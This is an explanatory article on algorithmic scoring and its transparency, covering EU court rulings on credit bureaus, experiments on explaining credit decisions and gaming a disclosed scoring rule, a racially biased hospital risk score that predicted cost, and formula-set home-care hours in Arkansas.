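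SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused one applicant because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the bureau what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

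The Court of Justice held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, calculated its score automatically, and this was a form of profiling, which the article expressly covers. The score significantly affected the applicant because, on the German court's findings, a lender that received a poor score refused the loan in almost every case.

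The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which usually does not know how the bureau produced the score, but not from the bureau, which does.

The ruling did not prohibit credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The Court of Justice doubted that the German provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, but left the decision to the German court. Whether the ruling applies also depends on how lenders use the score, so a bureau whose score is only one of many things a lender weighs could argue that it falls outside Article 22.

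### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and trade secrets

The next dispute was over how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that the company had breached the GDPR, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The customer sued again, and the case, C-203/22, reached the Court of Justice, which decided it in February 2025.

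The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the company could describe several possible changes and not just the smallest. Any explanation must be good enough to let the customer contest the decision.

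A company that believes the explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy, and must decide case by case how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country may not fix the result in advance.

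The customer may therefore never see the weights in the model, but someone independent of the company can use them to check whether the company's explanation is honest. The customer still has to complain first, and may have to sue. In the Austrian case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the Court of Justice's decision.

### SCHUFA's score with published criteria

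SCHUFA has since designed a simpler score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 published criteria. They include unpaid debts, the age of a person's oldest credit card, time at the current address and instalment loans taken out in the past year. SCHUFA planned to introduce the score in early 2026. As with the invented scorecard above, people can see how many points they got for each criterion.

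The new score addresses both secrecy and complexity, at least in SCHUFA's own calculation. A person who finds that she lost points for a debt she has already paid knows what to dispute. She still cannot tell from the score alone whether a particular lender will approve her.

Publishing the criteria does not show that people fare better. Showing that would require comparing approvals, interest rates, corrected errors and defaults under the old and new scores. People with little credit history would deserve particular attention, because someone who has recently moved to Germany, for example, is likely to have a new address, bank account and card, and can do little except wait for these to age.

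### New duties for European lenders

The two rulings concerned companies that sell scores. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers lenders. Under Article 18, if a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view and ask for a review.

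The directive also requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. US notice rules contain no comparable limit on data. A lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose this if it was a principal reason for the refusal, but the rules don't require the lender to show that the car's age is relevant.

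The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Unless the European Parliament and member states' governments adopted the delay, the duties already apply. Article 86 of the Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that the directive's right to an explanation is the one that matters for consumer credit.

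Górski doubts that a technical explanation can do what these laws promise. A consumer may learn only that an AI system was involved, or may receive formulas and weights with no account of how they relate to her situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper and the consumer is no better informed. On Górski's broader reading of the law, the lender would also have to justify its reasons by legal and social standards. In the invented example, it would have to defend, not just report, the rule that a four-year-old account earns 15 points fewer than a twelve-year-old one. The Court of Justice did not require this in either ruling. Górski's argument is legal and philosophical, and only experiments can establish whether explanations of any kind help the people who receive them.

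## Experiments that showed people how they were scored

Three large experiments tested what people do with information about how an algorithm scores them. In each, researchers randomly chose which information each person received, so differences between the groups can't be due to who sought the information out. One was an online study in the UK, one followed student borrowers in the US, and one ran on smartphones in Kenya.

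### Spotting wrong credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of explaining a credit decision in an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, published the study. Participants imagined that they had made five credit-card applications and chose whether to accept or challenge each result. They knew that the lender had used an algorithm that could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

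The researchers used real credit files to build a simple model that predicted missed payments. Of the five decisions, one approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the lender's data wrongly listed a debt-collection account. In another, the algorithm refused someone because of a debt-collection account and did not factor in an income of £180,000 and light use of credit. In the last, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

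All participants saw the same applicants and results, but each received one of four explanations. A "data overview" listed all the facts available to the algorithm, including any it had not used, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. A list of main factors gave only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third version added averages and sources to this list, and a fourth also gave the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives an example in which the rule was to accept an applicant with no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the past two years.

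The table shows the results for the data overview, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other explanations scored.

| Result | Data overview | Main factors | Main factors, averages and sources | The same plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
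| Spotted failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw the data overview judged the decisions best, although it revealed the least about how the algorithm worked. Greater suspicion alone does not explain this, since more than 90% of participants in every group accepted the correct refusal. People who saw the other explanations were 16 to 18 points better at naming the fact the algorithm weighted most heavily. They also felt better informed and more confident, but they accepted more bad decisions.

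Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the algorithm's logic led people to check whether it had followed its rule, when they should have asked whether the rule made sense. Consistent with this, adding the exact rule reduced the share who spotted the algorithm's reliance on one fact (from 71% to 59%) and the share who spotted its failure to consider relevant facts (from 36% to 31%).

There may also be a simpler reason. The data overview showed the applicant's £280,000 income next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000, so it would have stood out. The other explanations left out any information the algorithm had not used, although participants could still find it in the applicant's profile.

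A US adverse action notice is most like the list of main factors. Judging by these results, such a notice might help an applicant spot an error in their record, but it might also make a poor rule look reasonable.

Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations is better than none. The researchers decided which refusals were wrong by using their own predictions of who would miss payments, and a real lender might defend some of those refusals, such as refusing a high earner with a recent debt in collection. Participants judged invented people's applications, whereas a real applicant knows her own finances and has more reason to study the letter.

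### Emails about a credit score

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports an experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender. In June 2015 Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website, along with two reasons for each score. Every three months it emailed about 90% of the customers, chosen at random, to say that an updated score was available, but the email did not contain the score. The other customers received no emails but could still find their scores on the website.

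After a year, 21.4% of the people assigned to receive emails had looked at their score, about 8 percentage points more than in the group without emails. In the group without emails, 17.5% had recently been at least 30 days late with a payment. The emails lowered the late-payment rate by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average credit score by 0.7 points, from about 676.

For every 1,000 people who received emails, about 80 more looked at their scores and seven fewer paid late. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, those seven were among the 80, and looking cut a person's chance of paying late by about 9 percentage points, as Homonoff and colleagues estimate. That estimate is too high if the emails themselves reminded some people to pay their bills. The 0.7-point effect of sending the emails does not depend on how they worked.

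People with low scores, but not the lowest, benefited most. In the second-lowest tenth, with scores between 600 and 638, late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points in the other nine tenths. By the end of the second year, the overall effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, though most of the gain in credit scores remained.

Sallie Mae also surveyed its customers after a year. People who had received emails were 7.1 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was, and less likely to overestimate it. They were no better at identifying good credit habits, which most people in both groups already knew. Fewer than 1% of customers answered, so the survey may not represent the rest.

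Homonoff and colleagues think the emails worked partly by correcting people's overconfidence about their credit. The two reasons listed beside the score may have helped, but they can't explain the whole effect, because late payments also fell among people whose reasons gave them nothing to act on, such as the length of their credit history. FICO's formula remained secret, so people can benefit from learning their score even when they can't see how it was calculated.

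The experiment did not measure whether anyone got a loan or a lower interest rate as a result. Homonoff and colleagues cite an estimate that, for people with scores between 600 and 700, a 10-point increase goes with an interest rate a third of a percentage point lower on a new credit card. By that estimate, the average gain of 0.7 points would lower the rate by only about 0.02 of a percentage point, and the 8.2 points they attribute to looking at the score would lower it by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Avoiding late fees is a more immediate benefit. Credit files also don't show whether people paid these bills by cutting their savings or falling behind elsewhere.

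### A scoring rule that people could see

Many Kenyans borrow through smartphone apps that score them partly on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to use it. Financial regulations prevented them from lending, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. In the main test, it offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if a person's phone use suggested a particular characteristic, such as a high income.

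Each week the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either only the target and the possible reward, or the whole rule and a calculator to work out the payment. One rule, quoted in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, started at 200 shillings. It subtracted 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and another for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 shillings for every 10 calls made.

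People who saw only the target often guessed wrong about what would earn them more. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people saw the rule. Most individual estimates were imprecise, but the overall pattern suggests that people used what they learned.

This made the app's estimates less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues measured the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid with correct information about them, both under a standard rule and under one designed to withstand manipulation.

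| Rule | Typical error when hidden | Typical error when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed for disclosure | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule hidden, showing it to people raised the error by 23%, while switching to the redesigned rule and showing that raised the error by only 9.3%. An app owner could also use the redesigned rule without showing it, and compared with that option, showing it raised the error by about 11%.

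To design the rule, the researchers had to predict how people would respond to it. Suppose someone naturally sends *x*₀ texts a week and the rule pays *β* for each text. Changing a habit takes effort, and the model assumes that sending *x* texts instead costs the person ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², where *c* measures how hard the habit is to change. The person does best by choosing

*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated *c*, which measures how hard a habit is to change, by paying people to change one habit at a time. One payment, for example, was 12 shillings for each incoming call. The estimate was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so texting was much easier to change. The standard rule for guessing income subtracted 0.395 shillings per text sent and added 0.625 per call made. The model predicts that a typical person would respond to those two incentives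 by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only one more call.

The app could adjust if everyone sent 11 fewer texts, but some people find it easier than others to change how they use their phones. Once people know the rule, someone who sends few texts may have a high income or may just be good at adapting to the rule. The redesigned rule therefore reduced the penalty per text to 0.107 shillings, while the payment per call fell only slightly, to 0.542.

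These effects may be larger or smaller in real lending. The app predicted income and other characteristics, not loan repayment, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. According to the appendix, the researchers favoured targets for which the two rules differed, so their rules may have been unusually easy to manipulate. But each test lasted only a week, and borrowers with more time, and more money at stake, might find more ways to manipulate a rule.

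A more accurate rule does not necessarily benefit the people it scores. Participants who could see the rule earned an average of $3.54 a week under the redesigned version, compared with $3.96 under the standard one.

### Gaming, copying and a less flattering reason for secrecy

Companies that keep their scoring rules secret usually say that applicants would game a published rule or that competitors would copy it. Gaming wastes applicants' effort and makes the score less informative, so a lender may approve people who cannot repay. Copying lets competitors profit from research they did not pay for, which may discourage companies from doing such research.

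Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both dangers can be real but argue that regulators should not take companies' word for them. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others serves their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations that make important decisions about people act, to varying degrees, on the public's behalf. Secrecy lets them hide bias, inefficiency or careless design, and the public cannot tell whether their warnings about gaming are sincere.

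They also define gaming narrowly, as undesirable behaviour that earns someone a benefit they should not have. By this definition, a Kenyan participant who sent fewer texts to appear richer was gaming the score, but the Sallie Mae customers who began paying on time were not, even if they did so because they learned that late payments hurt their scores.

Cofone and Strandburg propose first disclosing information of little use to applicants or competitors, such as how often a system makes each type of mistake and how its results differ between groups. Large disparities or lopsided errors would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut.

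Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would repay, but wrongly approves only 10 of every 1,000 who would default. The lender loses money on the defaults, while applicants bear most of the harm from the mistaken refusals. That imbalance would be a reason to examine the lender's model more closely. The lender might then have to give a regulator more detail without publishing it.

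In lending, the selective labels problem makes this hard, because a lender usually cannot count its mistaken refusals. Even an honest lender may make more mistakes about minority applicants because, as Blattner and Nelson found, their credit files are less informative. A disparity can therefore justify asking questions, but it does not prove that the lender designed its model badly.

### How far the Kenyan results support that argument

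The Kenyan experiment shows that gaming is a real problem. With only a week and a reward of up to $10, people made the standard rule substantially less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg cite theoretical work suggesting that publishing a rule can make it more accurate even if people game it, but in Kenya disclosure made both rules less accurate.

But the redesigned rule cut the loss of accuracy by 59%, which is good evidence that secrecy can protect poor design. If a lender says its score would stop working once applicants understood it, the score may depend too much on things that are easy to fake. The lender might be able to fix much of that weakness, but it has less reason to try while the score is secret.

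Keeping the scoring rules secret also does not reliably prevent manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's decisions, worked out its rules and took $30,000 in a day.

The experiment didn't measure how often companies use secrecy to hide bad models. The researchers wanted their rule to keep working after it was disclosed, whereas a company might rather keep its rule secret than pay to redesign it. Establishing a company's motives would take internal evidence, such as the records in the Earnest investigation.

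The results also come from an unusually complete form of disclosure, in which participants saw the exact payment for each call or text. They could not have learned how to earn more from the app's error rates alone, so the gaming defence is a weak objection to Cofone and Strandburg's initial proposal. It is a stronger objection to publishing exact weights, especially when a score uses habits that are easy to change. Payment history is harder to fake, because a borrower usually has to pay her bills to improve it.

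The Kenyan experiment did not test the worry about competitors copying a model, since nobody in it could profit by copying the app. Cofone and Strandburg point out that competitors might also use what they learn to develop something better. Where copying is a real danger, a regulator or court could examine the model in confidence, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### From a better explanation to a loan

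These three experiments did not measure whether a better explanation leads to more loans, lower interest rates or successful challenges. Belton and colleagues call for research on consumer outcomes other than spotting errors. To benefit from a refusal letter, an applicant has to open it, notice a mistake, complain and persuade the lender to change its decision. The FCA experiment tested only whether people would notice a mistake and choose to challenge it, and it paid them to get the answer right. Fewer than half of the Sallie Mae customers who were sent emails opened even one in the first year.

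Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people because of mistakes in their records, and half of them read the refusal letter. If a better explanation raises the share of readers who spot the mistake from 92% to 94%, ten more people will notice it. If everyone read the original letter instead, 460 more would notice it. Even then, few would get a loan if the lender rarely corrected its decisions.

A lender could test the whole process by randomly sending refused applicants different explanations and following them for a year or two. It would need to record who disputed the decision, whether the lender had made a mistake, who later got a loan there or elsewhere, and whether those borrowers repaid.

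## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for illness

A lender has to tell applicants when it refuses them, but a hospital may tell a patient nothing when it doesn't offer her extra help, and she may not know that software ranked her against other patients. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose people for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in the journal *Science* that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

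### How a high score led to extra care

Many large health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex needs, such as those with both diabetes and heart failure. Staff give these patients extra attention to try to prevent flare-ups that would put them in hospital. The help is expensive and places are limited, so a health system has to decide who needs it most.

Patients whose risk score was in the 97th percentile or above were automatically candidates for enrolment, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, which summarises the research. Those between the 55th and 96th percentiles were possible candidates, depending on what their doctors said. Patients with low scores were unlikely to be considered.

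### Equal scores and unequal health

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large health system. They had the insurance claims needed to calculate each patient's score and medical records showing how ill each patient was, so they could check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill.

Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from a health-care research foundation.

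A count of diagnoses probably understates illness among patients who have trouble getting care, because doctors cannot diagnose people who never come to see them. The researchers also looked at test results. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients, and worse results for anaemia and cholesterol.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

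Of the patients selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if Black and white patients at the threshold had been equally ill.

To get this figure, the researchers replaced a relatively healthy white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it. They repeated this until the next white patient was no healthier than the next Black patient.

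In an invented example, a programme uses the score to assign ten places, eight to white patients and two to Black patients. The four healthiest white patients with places have one, two, three and four illnesses, while the four sickest Black patients without places have six, five, four and three.

| Exchange | White patient's illnesses | Black patient's illnesses | Black patients in the programme afterwards |
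|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth (not made) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The exchanges stop after the third because the next white patient is sicker than the next Black patient. By then, Black patients' share of the programme has risen from 20% to 50%.

The fault in the score appeared only when the researchers took illness into account. The percentages alone could have suggested that the score favoured Black patients, because they made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those selected.

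The 46.5% figure measures the gap, but a better score would not necessarily produce that percentage. The researchers only replaced white patients with Black patients, so very sick white patients below the threshold stayed there. A score that ranked everyone by illness would also have moved some of those patients above it.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The score predicted patients' future medical costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But health systems used the score to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

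Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses, and a programme accepts anyone whose care is predicted to cost at least $6,000 in the coming year.

| | Ruth, who is white | Denise, who is Black |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Clinic visits | 12, costing $3,600 | 5, costing $1,500 |
| Tests and medicines | $4,400 | $2,500 |
| Total cost, correctly predicted | $8,000 | $4,000 |
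| Offered extra care | Yes | No |

Denise sees her doctor less often because she has no car and cannot easily take time off work. The model correctly predicts that she will cost less, so the programme passes her over. Ruth, whose care costs $2,000 an illness, would qualify with three illnesses, while Denise, whose care costs $1,000 an illness, would need six.

Near the threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 illnesses and White patients 3.8 at equal cost. If every illness cost the same to treat, this would mean that health systems spent about 21% less per illness on Black patients, but the real difference was smaller.

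Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) discuss several reasons for such differences in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use these tools. Black patients are more likely to have inadequate insurance or no reliable way to get to a hospital. There is also evidence that doctors recommend less treatment for them. The researchers thought trust and communication might matter too.

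There were reasons to choose cost as the target. Sick people generally cost more to treat, spending is easy to find in insurance records, and other scores of this kind also predicted it. Removing race from the model would not have helped, because the model already did not use race or income. It could predict the difference in spending from other information.

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that race may be a useful input when the target is right, because it can help a model predict illness more accurately. Removing race does not fix a wrong target. The mortgage models that Fuster and colleagues studied had a different problem, since their target was default itself and the disparity came mainly from the flexibility of the model.

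### Training the model to predict illness

Because the fault lay in what the score was trained to predict, the researchers trained models to predict other things from the same kind of data. One predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and another predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They compared these with their own model of total cost, which is why the table starts at 14% rather than 17.7%.

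| Target variable | Black share of the highest-priority group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14% |
| Avoidable cost | 21% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 27% |

Predicting chronic illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share, with no other change to the method. Even a narrower measure of cost made a considerable difference, perhaps because an emergency admission is a better sign of unmet need than a routine appointment.

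The researchers also took their findings to the company that made the score. The company found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. The bias was the number of extra chronic illnesses that Black patients had compared with white patients with the same score. NIHCM reports that the new version reduced this number by 84%, while Chicago Booth puts the figure at 86%.

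These results show who would have been selected, but how many Black patients became sicker because they missed out also depends on how many of the selected patients enrolled and how much the programmes helped them. Tens of millions of people are scored each year, and most of them would not have been selected under any target, though articles about the study often say that the score affected them all.

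### What part opacity played

Patients generally did not know about the score. The study did not name the product or its developer. Eight of the largest US health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Wyden (2024), as chair of the Senate Finance Committee, identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

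But the bias came from predicting cost, not from secrecy or complexity. A short, published formula that predicted cost would have had the same fault. The researchers found the fault without an account of how the model worked inside. They compared its scores with patients' later costs, which it predicted well, and then with patients' health, which showed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Obermeyer (2024) drew a lesson from this in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the same Senate committee. Obermeyer suggested that public programmes such as Medicare could require developers to say plainly what their models predict, and test the predictions on independent data, overall and for particular groups. This would not require "opening the black box", so developers could keep their trade secrets. Obermeyer has an interest in such testing as a co-founder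 of Dandelion Health, a company that offers it free with funding from charitable foundations.

Even people using the score could have trouble finding out its target variable, the quantity it predicted. Obermeyer told the senators that many developers said their models predicted "health risks" or "health needs" when the models predicted cost. In an imaginary example in the *Playbook*, an employee asks a colleague what the hospital's "risk engine" predicts, and the colleague replies that it predicts risk. The employee has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts total medical spending over the next year.

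A routine accuracy check would not have helped either. It would have shown that predicted costs closely matched actual costs for both races, which would have been falsely reassuring. Obermeyer and colleagues say that no automated check can detect a badly chosen target, because someone first has to decide what the model should predict.

Opacity may still have helped the bias persist. Even a patient who knew her own score would have learned little from it, because the bias shows up only when someone compares scores and medical records across many patients. Health systems had the data to do that, but patients did not.

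Testing the outputs also helps an auditor more than it helps a patient who wants to contest her own case. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group for people on low incomes, told the committee that trade secrets should not prevent transparency. It argued that people in public programmes such as Medicaid have specific legal rights that require more transparency.

### The same mistake in other medical tools

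By 2021 the researchers had repeated their analysis with other organisations and found the same problem in other scores that predicted cost. In their experience, a badly chosen target was a much more common cause of bias than unrepresentative data. They also found a high risk of bias in some tools that predicted things other than cost.

| Tool | What it should identify | What it uses instead |
|---|---|---|
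| Emergency triage | Patients who need immediate attention | A nurse's judgement and the resources a patient is likely to use |
| Clinic scheduling | Patients who will choose not to attend | Any missed appointment, including one missed for lack of transport |
| Prediction of new disease | Patients who will become ill | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer |
| Grading of knee X-rays | The severity of arthritis | The damage that a radiologist can see |

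Most of these entries are warnings about what might go wrong, but for emergency triage, the researchers tested the concern at a large academic medical centre. Nearly every American emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules for deciding whom to see first. The medical centre worried that the index's reliance on expected resource use would disadvantage some patients, because the amount of care people receive varies with their race and insurance.

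A group of emergency doctors and nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers looked for these in patients' records. The index was much better at catching them in white patients than in Black patients. The *Playbook* gives no figures for the difference.

The researchers judged the triage rules mainly by how many critical cases they missed. A quick examination uses few resources, and a false alarm does less harm than leaving a very sick person in the waiting room. In a care-management programme, false alarms matter as well as missed cases, because giving a place to someone who does not need it denies one to someone who does.

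Another organisation wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on all its patients would have treated those without a blood-sugar test as if their results were normal, although some had never had access to a test. The researchers instead trained a model only on people with test results and used it to estimate the risk for everyone else. The organisation planned to send at-home tests to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Early results suggested that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

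These examples come from the researchers who found the original problem, working with organisations that had invited them in. They show that the mistake occurs in more than one product, but not how common it is. In February 2024, more than four years after the *Science* article, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

### US rules on discrimination by clinical tools

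Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include tools that assess a patient's health, recommend care or help an insurer review it, as Landauer, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*. A paper flowchart for triage also counts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

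Since May 2025, health-care organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty covers formulas that adjust estimates of kidney function for race, but it would not have covered the care-management score, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied to the score.

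It is uncertain how actively HHS will enforce these rules. As the compliance date approached, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online compliance guides. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but not the section on clinical tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

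A more important change for scores like this one came in July 2026, the same week the CFPB's similar rule on lending took effect. HHS (2026) removed disparate-impact liability, which does not depend on intent, from its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS did not invite public comment first, and the change took effect immediately, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, an announcement from LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

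The care-management score had a discriminatory effect, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone intended it. The July rule concerns Title VI, while the rule on clinical tools comes under section 1557. Because section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, a hospital investigated for using a similar score might argue that it broke the law only if it meant to discriminate.

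Separate federal rules require certain medical-records software to come with information, sometimes called a model card, about its predictive tools. Users must be able to find out, for example, whether a tool relies on patients' demographic or social data. Landauer and colleagues report that more than 96% of hospitals use software certified under these rules. The information goes to doctors and hospitals, who decide whether to act on it, rather than to patients.

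In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC, the federal office responsible for health technology, has proposed abolishing the model-card requirement. The office argues that the cards have not proved useful in clinical practice, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A card that listed only a model's inputs would indeed have done little to expose the problem with the care-management score, since race was not one of them. But if the card had listed the score's target as "next year's medical spending", a hospital would have had reason to ask whether it wanted to predict spending.

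## Home-care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Idaho

In Arkansas and Idaho, formulas decided how much help disabled people got with getting out of bed, eating and using the toilet. Both states pay for this help through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so that people who qualify for a nursing home or other institution can live at home with paid carers. Each state sets its own rules for who qualifies and how much care they get, as Osman, Paul and Weil explain in *Calculated Need*.

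### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited each person, asked about their health and abilities, and decided how many hours of home care they would get. The limit was 56 hours a week in the programme for people under 65. In January 2016 the state merged that programme with one for older people to form ARChoices, and stopped letting nurses set the hours.

Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula now converted the answers into hours of home care. The formula sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers challenged the system. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that the formula used only about 60 of the answers. It worked like a flowchart and took up about 20 printed pages.

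Nurses scored many abilities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. In an invented example, a woman who scores 4 for eating is placed in a group that gets 37 hours a week. With a 3, she would be placed in a group that gets 28, which is about 39 fewer hours a month.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, faced the same cut. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, was to go from 46 hours to 35.

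A May 2016 review by the Arkansas Department of Human Services found that 47% of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The department said many people had gained hours, but by mid-2017 it had released no figures on the size of the cuts or increases, according to Legal Aid. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the formula reduced care overall or mostly moved it from some people to others.

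The seven people who sued in state court said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They were probably among the worst affected. The harms they described included going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to a case summary by the legal-research service Midpage (2017). The Arkansas Supreme Court accepted that money could not make up for such harm.

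### An error that came out at trial

Ledgerwood and Jacobs had first sued in federal court in May 2016. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, did not know at first that the state was using an algorithm. Nurses had told people only that the computer had decided.

At the trial that October, De Liban questioned Brant Fries, a professor who leads InterRAI, the nonprofit research group that designed the formula. He asked whether Fries could use a person's assessment to assign them to a group himself. Fries did this with Jacobs's answers and got a different result than the state's software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours.

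The company that ran the software had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. The company's president accepted blame for the cerebral palsy error, but said the company had believed it was using the right version of the formula.

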